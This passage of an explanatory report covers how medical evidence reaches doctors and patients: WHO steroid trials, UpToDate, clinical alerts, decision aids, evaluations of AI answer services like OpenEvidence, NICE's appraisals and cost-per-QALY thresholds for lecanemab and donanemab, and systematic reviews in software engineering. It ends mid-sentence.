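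Cochrane's steroid review did not include ACT in its pooled results. Chalmers explains that the trial didn't qualify, because the review covered tests of the drug and ACT tested a way of promoting it. Leaving it out was defensible, and Cochrane's editors planned to cover ACT in a separate review of ways of promoting treatments. But a health minister deciding whether to promote steroids needed both reviews, and could easily have read only the better-known steroid review.

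The WHO responded in 2015 by attaching conditions to its advice. It said staff should give steroids only if they can date the pregnancy accurately, expect the birth soon, see no sign of infection in the mother, and can provide adequate care for both the birth and a premature baby. The WHO then sponsored a placebo-controlled trial in hospitals that could reasonably meet those conditions. The trial, reported in *Antenatal dexamethasone for early preterm birth in low-resource countries* (2020), enrolled 2,852 women between 26 and 34 weeks pregnant at 29 hospitals in Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan.

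In the steroid group, 19.6% of newborns died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% in the placebo group (risk ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.72 to 0.97). Treatment prevented one death for every 25 women treated and did not increase infections in mothers. The investigators stopped the trial early because of the benefit, as in the first trials of bisoprolol and Xigris, but this result rests on more than 600 deaths, so chance is less likely to have inflated it much.

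The investigators wrote that their trial had allayed the concerns raised by ACT, but it did so only for the drug, not for campaigns to promote it. Doctors in the WHO trial confirmed each woman's stage of pregnancy by ultrasound, and about 90% of the babies were born premature. The organisers also supplied every hospital with ultrasound machines, breathing support for newborns and oxygen monitors. A ministry that introduced the injections without this equipment would be closer to repeating ACT than the WHO trial.

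Accurate dating matters more because the case for steroids is weaker a few weeks later in pregnancy. *Antenatal Corticosteroid Administration in Late Preterm Singleton Pregnancies* describes an American trial in which steroids given between 34 and 37 weeks reduced newborns' breathing problems but made low blood sugar 60% more common. It also cites a WHO trial at this stage that found no reduction in deaths or severe breathing trouble. In late 2024, a larger WHO trial dropped its placebo group under rules set in advance and then compared two steroid regimens, which suggests steroids were doing better than placebo. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Antenatal corticosteroids for women at risk of birth in the late preterm* (2021), still had no results when the organisers last edited it in April 2026.

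## UpToDate, decision aids and AI answers at the point of care

The programmes that raised steroid use each promoted a single recommendation, but a general doctor has to keep up with hundreds. Leong, Kallis and colleagues (2025), in *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis*, count 48 new guidelines and 28 updated ones from NICE in 2023. They also cite observational research showing that doctors rarely open guidelines at work. Doctors look things up when a patient raises a question, and most prefer a short summary that someone else has prepared.

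### A few minutes per question

Doctors have far more questions than they have time to answer. They have 0.4 to 0.8 questions per patient, and about two-thirds are never answered, according to a systematic review cited in *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform*. *Clinical questions in primary care* reports that doctors typically spend less than two or three minutes looking for an answer. Finding one in MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, can take about 30 minutes, according to *Text summarization as a decision support aid*.

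Clinicians also get many answers wrong when they search the literature. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* cites two experiments in which clinicians answered questions with and without a search system. The system raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 50% in one experiment and from 32% to 46% in the other, so about half the answers were still wrong.

A Cochrane review saves the doctor from searching for studies, but it covers one question in great detail. A guideline covers a whole disease, so the doctor has to find the one line that applies.

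### UpToDate

Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, an online reference work that many hospitals subscribe to for their doctors. Specialists write each topic, and staff doctors and outside section editors review it, according to the company's *Editorial Policy*. The editors follow more than 420 journals, according to the company's *Make informed clinical decisions based on the best available evidence*, and revise topics continuously rather than in editions. Each topic ends with a summary and recommendations, which doctors can read on their own when short of time.

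UpToDate has graded its recommendations with GRADE since 2006, and Gordon Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE, regularly visits its office to train the editors (Wolters Kluwer's *What is UpToDate clinical intelligence built on?*). Guyatt also co-wrote *UpToDate adherence to GRADE criteria for strong recommendations* (2017), which covers 9,451 graded recommendations. About 31% were strong, and 12% of the strong ones had only low or very low certainty evidence behind them. The researchers examined 349 of these low-certainty strong recommendations and judged that 204 fitted one of GRADE's accepted exceptions and 60 should have been graded as weak.

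Competitors have sometimes updated faster than UpToDate. Rita Banzi and colleagues (2011) tracked how soon five products cited 128 new systematic reviews. After nine months, DynaMed had cited 87% of them, while UpToDate and the other three had each cited less than half. Citing a review doesn't mean that an editor used it well, and these results are now old. Prorok and colleagues (2012) compared ten products and found that they differed widely in speed, quality and breadth.

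Some UpToDate authors have financial ties to the companies whose drugs they write about. Amber, Dhiman and Goodman (2014) checked articles on six conditions, including psoriasis and rheumatoid arthritis, and found declared conflicts in all six of UpToDate's articles and none of DynaMed's. They chose conditions with expensive or disputed treatments, so the result does not apply to the whole site. UpToDate's *Conflict of Interest policy* requires contributors to declare ties from the previous two years. Readers can see the relevant ones through a link at the top of each topic, though a doctor with two minutes is unlikely to follow it.

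### Do hospitals that use it do better?

*Use of UpToDate and Outcomes in US Hospitals* (Isaac, Zheng and Jha, 2012) compared hospitals that subscribed to UpToDate between 2004 and 2006 with hospitals that did not. The table shows outcomes for Medicare patients, adjusted for how ill they were and what kind of hospital treated them.

| | UpToDate hospitals (1,017) | Other hospitals (2,305) |
|---|---|---|
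| Teaching hospitals | 19% | 4% |
| In a city | 96% | 84% |
| Average stay | 5.6 days | 5.7 days |
| Deaths within 30 days, all patients | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| Deaths within 30 days, pneumonia | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, hip fracture | 8.8% | 8.6% |

The difference in deaths is one per 1,000 patients, and the difference for hip fracture could easily be due to chance. The study can't establish that UpToDate caused either difference or any of the others. The first two rows show that subscribers were a different kind of hospital, and adjustment accounts only for what researchers have measured. A hospital that pays for a reference work may also have a better library or managers who care more about quality.

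Isaac and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing each hospital before and after it subscribed. They also found shorter stays in hospitals that had subscribed for longer, and better quality-of-care scores mainly in smaller and non-teaching hospitals, where doctors may have fewer colleagues to ask. These patterns make a real effect more plausible, but stays could also have become shorter over time in hospitals that were improving for other reasons. A 100-bed hospital paid only about $10,600 a year, so a trial that gave subscriptions to randomly chosen hospitals would have been affordable.

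UpToDate paid for the study, though Isaac and colleagues report that it had no role in the design or analysis. An earlier comparison, *Association of a clinical knowledge support system with improved patient safety* (Bonis, Pickens and colleagues, 2008), found shorter hospital stays but no significant difference in deaths. Bonis, who worked for the company, said more research was needed to tell whether UpToDate caused the improvement or was just a marker of better hospitals. The company reprinted the paper with the slogan "Study confirms UpToDate improves outcomes". It later advertised the 2012 result as 11,500 lives saved over three years.

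### Prompts that appear without a search

Doctors have no reason to look up advice if they don't know it has changed. A computerised prompt avoids this problem by appearing in the patient's record, for example when a diabetic patient is due for an eye test or when two prescribed drugs interact.

Janice Kwan and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 controlled trials of such systems, with more than a million patients. Prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), about the same as the average for audit and feedback. Results varied widely, with gains of 10 points or more in a quarter of the trials.

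Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. They were often right to, because the patient had taken the flagged combination of drugs safely for years. But a doctor who dismisses 20 pointless alerts in a morning may dismiss the next one without reading it.

Making an alert harder to dismiss can also cause harm. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-total block on prescribing an antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The hospital's ethics board ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

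### Decision aids for patients

When a recommendation is conditional, a patient decision aid can help the doctor and patient choose. It sets out the options and the chance of each outcome, usually on paper or a screen.

The Mayo Clinic's Statin Choice decision aid, for instance, shows 100 faces. For a patient with a 20% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, 20 of the faces represent people who will have one without treatment. If a statin cuts the risk by a quarter, a second picture shows 15. The patient can see that 5 people in 100 benefit, 15 have a heart attack anyway, and 80 would not have had one even without the drug. "A quarter fewer heart attacks" describes the same effect but doesn't show how large the last two groups are.

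A Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues (2024) covered 209 trials of decision aids, with 107,698 participants in total. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. People who used one were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks (interval 1.61 to 2.34), and 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values (1.44 to 2.13). Using an aid during the appointment added about a minute and a half.

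The aids can also change what people choose. In the 2017 edition of the review, people who used one were 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, although the confidence interval ran from 25% less likely to no difference. How well people's choices match their values is a better measure of success than the number of operations, because neither a fall nor a rise is an improvement in itself.

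### AI answer services

Doctors can now type a question and get a written answer in seconds. The American company OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI both use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and a language model uses the results to write an answer with references.

OpenEvidence draws on journal articles, including some it licenses from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the service. According to Wolters Kluwer, as reported in 鲁网's *威科UpToDate Expert AI亮相第20届中国医院院长年会* (2026), Expert AI draws on UpToDate topics, whose evidence the editors have already selected and graded, and displays its reasoning and assumptions. Using graded topics should make it less likely that a poor trial shapes the answer, but any error in a topic, or delay in updating it, will carry over.

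Doctors send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day. In July 2026 the company said that 40% of American doctors used it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). In October, *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that two-thirds did, and that the company was valued at $15 billion. Other researchers report that 66% of doctors use language models of any kind, so the October figure may not be for OpenEvidence alone.

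OpenEvidence has given doctors free access and earned money from advertising, though it now also sells to hospitals. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells subscriptions, 72% of doctors worried that advertisers could bias AI answers. None of the three main tests published in the summer of 2026 checked for such bias.

| Test | Questions | Who judged the answers | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
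| NYU Langone Health | 500 exam questions, 500 from an OpenAI test, 100 from NYU doctors | AI models for the first 1,000; 12 doctors for the rest | General AI models |
| University of California, San Francisco, and others | 620 from OpenEvidence users | 149 doctors | OpenEvidence |
| NOHARM (Stanford, Harvard and others) | 100 requests for specialist advice, plus variants | AI, using doctors' ratings of each possible action | Clinical AI services |

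Each of the first two tests may have favoured its winner. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) explains that two of NYU's three question sets were public, so the general models could have learned the answers in training, though they also did better on the 100 unpublished questions. NYU was also developing its own medical model.

The other comparison is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). OpenEvidence approached the team three days after NYU's results came out, and it supplied the questions and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 finished. They did not know which system had written which answer. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8 in 38% of comparisons, and in the rest they saw no difference or preferred Claude. They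 judged the answers against each other, not against an agreed correct one.

NOHARM is the most informative of the three because it measures potential harm and keeps most of its cases private. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases for *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). Following the advice of the four clinical services risked severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models and 37% for doing nothing. The study does not cover Expert AI because Wolters Kluwer had not given the researchers the automated access they needed.

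More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test. A doctor would often order that test anyway, so these percentages don't measure how many patients would be harmed. But the errors do show that a fluent answer with good references can leave out the most important step, and a reader in a hurry may not notice.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist doctors each handled six cases, some with AI and some without. AI improved their plans, but the doctors left out many of its good suggestions and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) cites a separate evaluation of OpenEvidence, in which doctors were very satisfied with answers that mostly reinforced their existing plans.

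Companies have advertised the results selectively. Doximity boasted that it had outranked OpenEvidence on NOHARM, although the difference was not statistically significant. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors in the randomised study had chosen it more often than all other chatbots combined, which shows popularity rather than accuracy. In July its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, ruled out giving researchers access for multiple-choice tests, but in September the company publicised a perfect score on one, MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

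None of these tests followed real patients. Nadler has called for studies comparing deaths and readmissions in health systems that adopted different tools. Such studies would have the same problem as the UpToDate studies unless researchers assigned the tools at random.

### What a usable answer contains

The evidence on beta-blockers before surgery fits into an entry that a doctor could read in 30 seconds:

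| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should a patient who isn't already taking a beta-blocker start one on the day of surgery? |
| Answer | No |
| Effects per 1,000 patients | 15 fewer heart attacks, 5 more strokes, 8 more deaths |
| Certainty | Moderate: most of the deaths come from one large trial, which used a heavy dose |
| Date | Month of the last search for trials |

Many summaries leave out how certain the evidence is. *Clinical questions in primary care* found that only a minority of answers came with a clear strength of recommendation. OpenEvidence began grading its sources in July, using a system that *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes as an application of GRADE. The system gives each answer a single letter, which loses GRADE's separate ratings for benefits and harms.

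AI services also make it harder to judge how old the evidence is, since a new answer may rest on old research. A program that ranks documents by publication date could treat Cochrane's reissued review of exercise for chronic fatigue as recent.

The entry also has to reach the doctor before the decision, ideally as they order metoprolol for a patient due for surgery the next morning. Publishers are moving their AI services into patient records for this reason. Wolters Kluwer agreed in November to pay up to $100 million for AgileMD, whose software puts treatment pathways in those records (Pennic, 2026, *Wolters Kluwer Acquires AgileMD for Up to $100M*). Elsevier is testing a rival tool, which reads the patient's chart, with 56 clinicians at four sites. The early evaluations measured how useful clinicians found it, not what happened to their patients (Health Data Management, 2026, *Elsevier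 reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts*).

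## NICE: evidence reviews tied to funding decisions

A doctor who finds the right advice in time may still be unable to follow it if nobody will pay for the treatment. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) reviews the evidence on new drugs and decides whether they are worth their cost. When it recommends one, the National Health Service (NHS) has to fund it.

### Binding and advisory guidance

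NICE is a public body founded in 1999. One of its two main kinds of guidance is the technology appraisal, which usually covers one drug or device for one use. If NICE recommends the treatment, regulations normally require the NHS to fund it within three months. Patients then have a right to the treatment if their doctor thinks it suits them, but no doctor has to prescribe it.

NICE's clinical guidelines, including its advice on lenses after cataract surgery, are advisory. NHS organisations are supposed to take them into account but have no legal duty to pay for what the guidelines recommend.

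Refusals are unusual. NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it appraises, about 70 a year.

### The steps of an appraisal

Lecanemab, one of the two approved Alzheimer's antibodies, has been through every stage of an appraisal.

| Step | What happens | Lecanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | NICE consults on which patients, comparisons and outcomes to consider | March to April 2023 |
| Company submission | The manufacturer supplies its trial evidence and an economic model | Invited in September 2023 |
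| Independent critique | An outside group checks the evidence and reruns the model with its own assumptions | Before the first meeting |
| Committee | Independent members question the company, doctors and patients, then vote or agree on a draft | May 2024 |
| Consultation | Companies, charities, professional bodies and the public comment on the draft | August to September 2024 |
| Final draft | The committee publishes its decision, and interested parties have about two weeks to appeal | June 2025 |
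| Appeal | A separate panel hears the complaint | January 2026, with a decision in March |

The scope serves the same purpose as the question at the start of a systematic review. Cochrane's reviewers then do their own search for trials, whereas NICE asks the company that wants to sell the drug to present the case for it. The outside group, here a firm called Kleijnen Systematic Reviews, then looks for weaknesses in the company's argument.

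The committee can repeat the meeting and consultation if it needs more evidence. It met three times before issuing its final draft on lecanemab. A company can appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable given the evidence. If the appeal panel agrees, it sends the appraisal back to the committee.

### Quality-adjusted life years

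NICE has to compare drugs that do very different things, so it measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health. Quality of life is scored on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as being dead, so a year at 0.6 counts as 0.6 QALYs.

The quality scores usually come from EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers ask members of the public how good or bad different combinations of answers would be, and use the results to convert each patient's answers into a single number.

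The committee then calculates the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost of each extra QALY:

ratio = (cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current treatment)

Suppose patients live for five years at a quality of 0.6, which makes 3 QALYs. A new drug raises the quality to 0.7 without extending their lives, so they get 3.5 QALYs, a gain of 0.5. (Ten more months of life at a quality of 0.6 would produce the same gain.) If the drug and everything needed to give it cost £16,000 more than current care, the ratio is £16,000/0.5, or £32,000 per QALY.

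Until 2026 the normal threshold was £20,000 to £30,000. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes*, committees would normally recommend a drug below that range and refuse one above it. Within the range they considered other factors, including how uncertain the estimate was. At £32,000, the drug in the example would have been refused.

The threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so a committee could accept the same drug if the evidence were firm. If the evidence were weaker, the company could cut its price by £3,500 per patient to lower the ratio to £25,000. NICE warns that people often mistake the threshold for a limit on spending per patient per year. A drug costing £100,000 can fall within the threshold if it gains enough QALYs.

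Committees can also give QALYs extra weight when an illness is very severe, and treatments for extremely rare diseases have a separate threshold of £100,000 to £300,000.

### The threshold and the American trade deal

The rise was the first since NICE was founded. It came with a UK–US agreement on drug prices, announced on 1 December 2025, in which the United States agreed to exempt British medicines from new tariffs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) reported that the NHS could spend 25% more on new medicines as a result.

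Ministers had no power to direct how NICE writes its guidance, so they consulted on changing the regulations. The UK government argued that the threshold is a matter of public policy, because it determines how much of the health budget goes on new treatments, and that an elected government should therefore set it.

The new range took effect at the start of April 2026, according to NICE (2026). It applies to appraisals already under way, but NICE will not reopen old refusals because of it. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year.

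So far the change covers only technology appraisals, not guidelines. The NHS may therefore pay more for a QALY from a new drug than for one from better physiotherapy, even though patients gain the same amount of health.

### Lecanemab and donanemab

NICE rejected lecanemab in draft guidance in August 2024 and March 2025, and in a final draft in June 2025. It also rejected donanemab three times. The committee considered each drug separately, whereas Cochrane's reviewers averaged results across seven antibodies.

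NICE accepted that both drugs work. In *Lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025), its committee used results for the patients covered by the British licence, which excludes people with two copies of the APOE4 gene. In this group lecanemab slowed the worsening of dementia by 0.58 points on the 18-point CDR-SB scale, compared with 0.45 points in the whole trial. NICE estimated that the two drugs delay the move from mild to moderate disease by four to six months. Patients and doctors told the committee that even this delay would matter, because it could mean more time driving, socialising and living independently.

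The drugs failed on cost. The table shows the cost per QALY that each party calculated.

| Who calculated it | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | £29,706 | About £27,000 |
| Outside reviewers | £82,719 | About £68,000 |
| Committee | £93,769 | About £69,000 |
| Level the committee would accept | About £20,000 | About £20,000 |

The committee set the acceptable level at the bottom of the old range because much was uncertain, especially how long the benefit lasts. Both drugs still fail under the higher threshold. Even the manufacturers' figures are above £25,000, and the committee's are about two to three times the new maximum.

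Much of the cost comes on top of the price of the drug. Patients need a lumbar puncture or scan to confirm that they have amyloid, a genetic test, repeated brain scans to check for swelling and bleeding, and regular infusions in hospital. NICE's *Donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025) reports that Eli Lilly estimated the cost of giving each infusion at £208, while NHS England estimated £432. Lecanemab patients have an infusion every two weeks, so at £432 each, giving the infusions would cost about £11,200 a year. Even if Eisai gave the drug away, a year of treatment would have to gain 0.45 QALYs to meet a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, unless it saved money elsewhere. Both manufacturers acknowledged that, on some assumptions, their drugs might not be cost-effective even if they were free.

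### The appeals

Both companies appealed, and each won on several points. The panel that heard Lilly's appeal upheld four of its complaints and dismissed three (NICE, *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, 2026).

Two of the four concerned Lilly's chance to respond. Lilly received NHS England's explanation of its infusion costs four days before the committee's last meeting, and checking it properly later took 58 hours. Lilly had not asked for a postponement, but the panel thought the figures were too important for such a short deadline. The panel also found that the committee had prevented Lilly from answering criticism of its long-term data.

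The third complaint was about unpaid care, which Lilly valued at nearly £21 billion a year across the UK. NICE normally counts only costs to the NHS and social services. The panel agreed that this was the standard method but said the committee should at least have considered an analysis that included unpaid care.

The fourth was about carers' health. The committee used a European study that measured carers' quality of life with EQ-5D. The score was 0.80 when the patient had mild dementia and 0.76 when it was severe, and about 38% of carers reported perfect health at either stage. Lilly had instead used ratings that members of the public gave to written descriptions of carers' lives, and these fell by roughly 30%.

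As a simplified example, suppose a drug keeps a patient in the mild stage for six months when they would otherwise have been in the severe stage, and the patient has 1.8 carers, the average the committee used. The carers gain 0.036 QALYs on the committee's figures, worth £900 at £25,000 per QALY, compared with more than 0.2 on Lilly's, worth over £5,000.

The panel called the committee's reliance on EQ-5D here illogical. This criticism seems right, because someone who looks after a person with severe dementia can be exhausted and isolated without having trouble walking or washing. But Lilly's figures have a weakness too, because people reading a bleak description may imagine a life worse than the one carers report. The right figure is probably between Lilly's and the one from EQ-5D.

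Eisai's appeal succeeded on similar grounds, according to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026). The committee met for a fourth time on 8 July. By the end of July, Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions and was negotiating a price with NHS England, but Lilly had not accepted them (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* (2026)). In early November the NHS still did not routinely fund either drug. BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block* reported that the former prime minister had joined 48 specialists and former ministers in calling for a special dementia drugs fund.

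### Licensed but not funded

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, licensed lecanemab on the day NICE first rejected it. The decisions are compatible because the MHRA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms for the patients who take it, regardless of price, while NICE considers whether the same money would do more good for other patients. People can still buy either drug privately (pharmaphorum, *UK needs 'clearer path for dementia diagnosis and treatment'*, 2026), so for now access depends on whether they can afford it.

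The two questions are easier to separate for lenacapavir, a six-monthly injection to prevent HIV, because nobody seriously disputes that it works. The MHRA approved it in December 2025, and NICE turned it down in draft guidance the following September. Collins (2026), writing for an HIV advocacy group in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, blames the price. The NHS already offers cheap daily pills that prevent HIV, so the injection adds much less benefit than its near-perfect protection suggests, except for people who can't take pills reliably.

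### Does a duty to fund change what doctors do?

Publishing advice usually changes practice by only a few percentage points. Evidence is mixed on whether guaranteeing funding helps, though it ought to when cost stops doctors from following the advice.

Trevor Sheldon and colleagues (2004) examined prescribing records, patients' notes and the use of devices and operations after some of NICE's earliest appraisals. Prescribing of taxanes for cancer and of orlistat for obesity rose in line with the guidance. Prescribing of the older Alzheimer's drugs also moved in the recommended direction, but it was unclear whether NICE caused the change. The researchers saw no change in the use of hearing aids, hip replacements, implanted defibrillators or keyhole surgery for hernias. These appraisals came out before the duty to fund began in January 2002, so the results are only a partial test of that duty.

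Gaps in access remained after the duty to pay took effect. NICE recommended insulin pumps for some people with type 1 diabetes in 2008, but an audit five years later found that only about 6% of adults with the disease had one, at most half of what NICE had expected. Pumps require specialist nurses and patient training, which a duty to pay does not provide. The NHS can also get permission to delay introducing a treatment. When NICE recommended the weight-loss drug tirzepatide in December 2024, it gave the NHS up to 12 years to introduce the drug fully. The NHS planned to treat about 220,000 of an estimated 3.4 million eligible people in the first three years.

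Guidelines are limited by the same shortages and do not come with guaranteed funding. Experts told the lecanemab committee that doctors do not always follow NICE's dementia guideline, because some areas lack the recommended tests and specialist services.

Nobody has fairly compared NICE's appraisals with its guidelines, and it would be difficult to do because appraisals mostly cover new drugs, which companies promote heavily, while guidelines often recommend changes in how a clinic works. Faster uptake after appraisals could therefore have little to do with the legal duty to fund recommended drugs. The duty most likely stops local managers from refusing a drug because of its cost, but it doesn't remove other delays. For example, many patients would still have to wait for a scan if NICE approved lecanemab.

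### Criticisms and NICE's replies

The most common complaint is delay. The appraisal of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab began in March 2023 and was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. Women in England with one type of breast cancer got the drug Enhertu almost three years after women in Scotland (pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026)). NICE replies that it gave the makers of the Alzheimer's drugs another chance to submit evidence, and that England came sixth of 36 European countries for the availability of medicines in a 2024 industry survey. The first point is fair, since a quick decision in 2024 would have been a refusal. The second doesn't address delay, because the ranking is based on how many drugs patients can get.

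Critics also object that NICE depends on evidence from companies. A minister confirmed in a written answer to a question in Parliament that these appraisals rely on information the companies provide (Smyth, 2025, *Alzheimer's Disease*). Lilly based its original case for donanemab on its larger trial and left out a smaller one, in which the benefit on CDR-SB was about half as large and not statistically significant. The outside reviewers asked for a meta-analysis of both trials. Lilly declined at first, then supplied a pooled analysis that the reviewers did not consider a proper meta-analysis.

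The checks worked in this case, since the reviewers' estimates were more than double the companies'. But some of the data and prices are confidential, so outsiders can't fully repeat the calculations. The sepsis guidelines raised similar worries about company money, but their panel had no independent team to challenge the company's case.

A more serious objection is that money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care, because the NHS has a limited budget. Huseyin Naci and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Lancet* that the new drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 gained patients 3.75 million QALYs and cost £75 billion. The same money could have produced about 5 million QALYs if spent on existing services. Their calculation assumes that ordinary NHS care produces a QALY for every £15,000, which is uncertain. If that figure is roughly right, other patients lose two QALYs for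 each one gained from a drug approved at £30,000 per QALY, and the new threshold makes that loss larger.

NICE does take displacement seriously when it refuses a drug. Its *Final draft guidance finds benefits of 2 Alzheimer’s treatments remain too small* gives the possible loss of other services as a reason for rejecting the antibodies. On the threshold, NICE replies that the government should decide how much to spend on a tax-funded service. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the government raised the threshold as part of a trade deal, not because anyone had shown that the NHS was getting poor value from its other spending. The drug industry had been lobbying for the rise, and its trade association, the ABPI, complained of "twenty years of stagnation" in *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*.

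Ministers have also bypassed NICE before. From 2010 the government used a separate Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) calculated that the fund had spent £1.27 billion by 2016, when NICE took over deciding which drugs it would cover. Of the 47 drug uses they examined, only 18 had trial evidence of longer survival, typically by about three months. The dementia fund that campaigners now want could also pay for drugs without good evidence of benefit unless someone applies NICE's tests to them.

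## Systematic reviews in software engineering

Software engineers have copied medicine's systematic reviews, but they have no guideline panels to turn the reviews into advice and no equivalent of NICE to make anyone act on it. Over two decades researchers have published hundreds of reviews of ways to design, write and test software. Few of these reviews contain advice a developer could follow, and developers rely mostly on their own experience.

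### The 2004 proposal

The idea dates from 2004, when Kitchenham, Dybå and Jørgensen complained in *Evidence-based Software Engineering* that companies chose their development methods by "fashion and hype". Cars and medical devices were coming to depend on software, and failures such as that of the London Ambulance Service's automated control system had already harmed people.

Evidence-based software engineering uses five steps adapted from a medical textbook. A practitioner turns a problem into an answerable question, finds the best evidence, appraises it, combines it with experience and the values of the people affected, and later checks how well the process worked. A doctor can do this for one patient, but in software a manager usually chooses the method for a whole team or company.

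Kitchenham and Charters published detailed guidelines for reviewers in 2007. Their method is close to Cochrane's, judging by the summary in *Rapid Reviews in Software Engineering* (Cartaxo, Pinto and Soares, 2020). Both methods require a protocol and have reviewers work in pairs.

Researchers took up the method quickly. *A Preliminary Search for Evidence on Government Software Engineering Practices* (Pizard, Porro and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 446 reviews published in leading journals and conferences before 2019. *Research Artifacts in Secondary Studies* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) found 537 in 15 journals between 2013 and 2023, and the yearly number rose from 27 to 79. The reviews also became easier to check. Researchers shared data or other working materials for only one of the 27 reviews from 2013, but for 62% of those from 2023.

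### Who uses the reviews

In *What Support do Systematic Reviews Provide for Evidence-informed Teaching about Software Engineering* (2020), Budgen, Brereton and colleagues looked for reviews they could use to teach students about professional practice. Of 276 reviews published by the end of 2015, they kept 49. They dropped reviews of research methods, reviews that didn't combine their studies' results, and reviews on subjects too advanced for an introductory course, so a specialist might have kept a few more. Even in the 49, the findings were often scattered across the last sections of the paper, and the team wrote to the reviews' authors to check that it had understood them.

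Cartaxo and colleagues also cite findings that only 32 of 120 reviews gave guidelines for practitioners, and that only 6 of 44 authors surveyed said their reviews had directly affected industry. Authors won't always hear when a company uses their work, but they also have good reason to claim influence when they can.

The best evidence on where developers get their opinions comes from a survey at Microsoft. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016) emailed about 2,500 of the company's software staff for *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, and 564 replied. The staff rated 16 claims about software from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then ranked the influences on their two strongest opinions. Personal experience came first (listed 1,033 times), followed by colleagues, then managers and mentors, then trade magazines. Research papers came fifth out of six (listed 257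 times), ahead only of "other".

Some of their beliefs matched the research and some did not:

| Claim | Average rating | Evidence, according to Devanbu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews improve quality | 4.48 | Among the best-supported findings in the field |
| Coding standards improve quality | 4.18 | One published study, which found little benefit |
| Fixing a bug is riskier than adding a feature | 2.63 | Fairly strong support |

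Colleagues also drew opposite conclusions from their experience. Staff working on an operating system tended to think that spreading a team across several sites harms quality, while staff on a web service tended to think it doesn't. Records from both projects showed very little effect.

The survey covered one company, fewer than a quarter of those invited replied, and none of its questions were about systematic reviews in particular. Doctors rarely open guidelines at work either, but they have UpToDate, whose editors read the research for them.

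### Pair programming and test-driven development

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) pooled experiments on a popular practice in which two people write code together at one computer. *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, by Rafique and Misic, pooled 27 studies of another popular practice, in which a programmer writes an automated test first and then the code that has to pass it.

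| | Pair programming | Test-driven development |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the code | Small improvement | Small improvement |
| Speed | Medium reduction in the time taken | Little or no effect on productivity |
| Total effort | Medium increase | – |
| Variation between studies | Significant | Larger quality gain and larger productivity loss in industrial studies |

A pair of programmers can finish a task sooner than one programmer and still cost more. If one programmer needs ten hours and a pair needs seven, the pair finishes three hours sooner but uses 14 hours of paid work.

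These are real findings, but a manager would struggle to act on them. Kitchenham and colleagues had predicted several of the reasons in 2004.

### Why the medical method fits badly

The first problem is a shortage of good experiments. Very few experiments on test-driven development have used professionals, according to Tosun, Dieste and colleagues, in *An industry experiment on the effects of test-driven development*, and theirs had 24. Small experiments miss many real effects, which also makes their positive results less trustworthy. Devanbu and colleagues give a formula for the share of statistically significant findings that are false:

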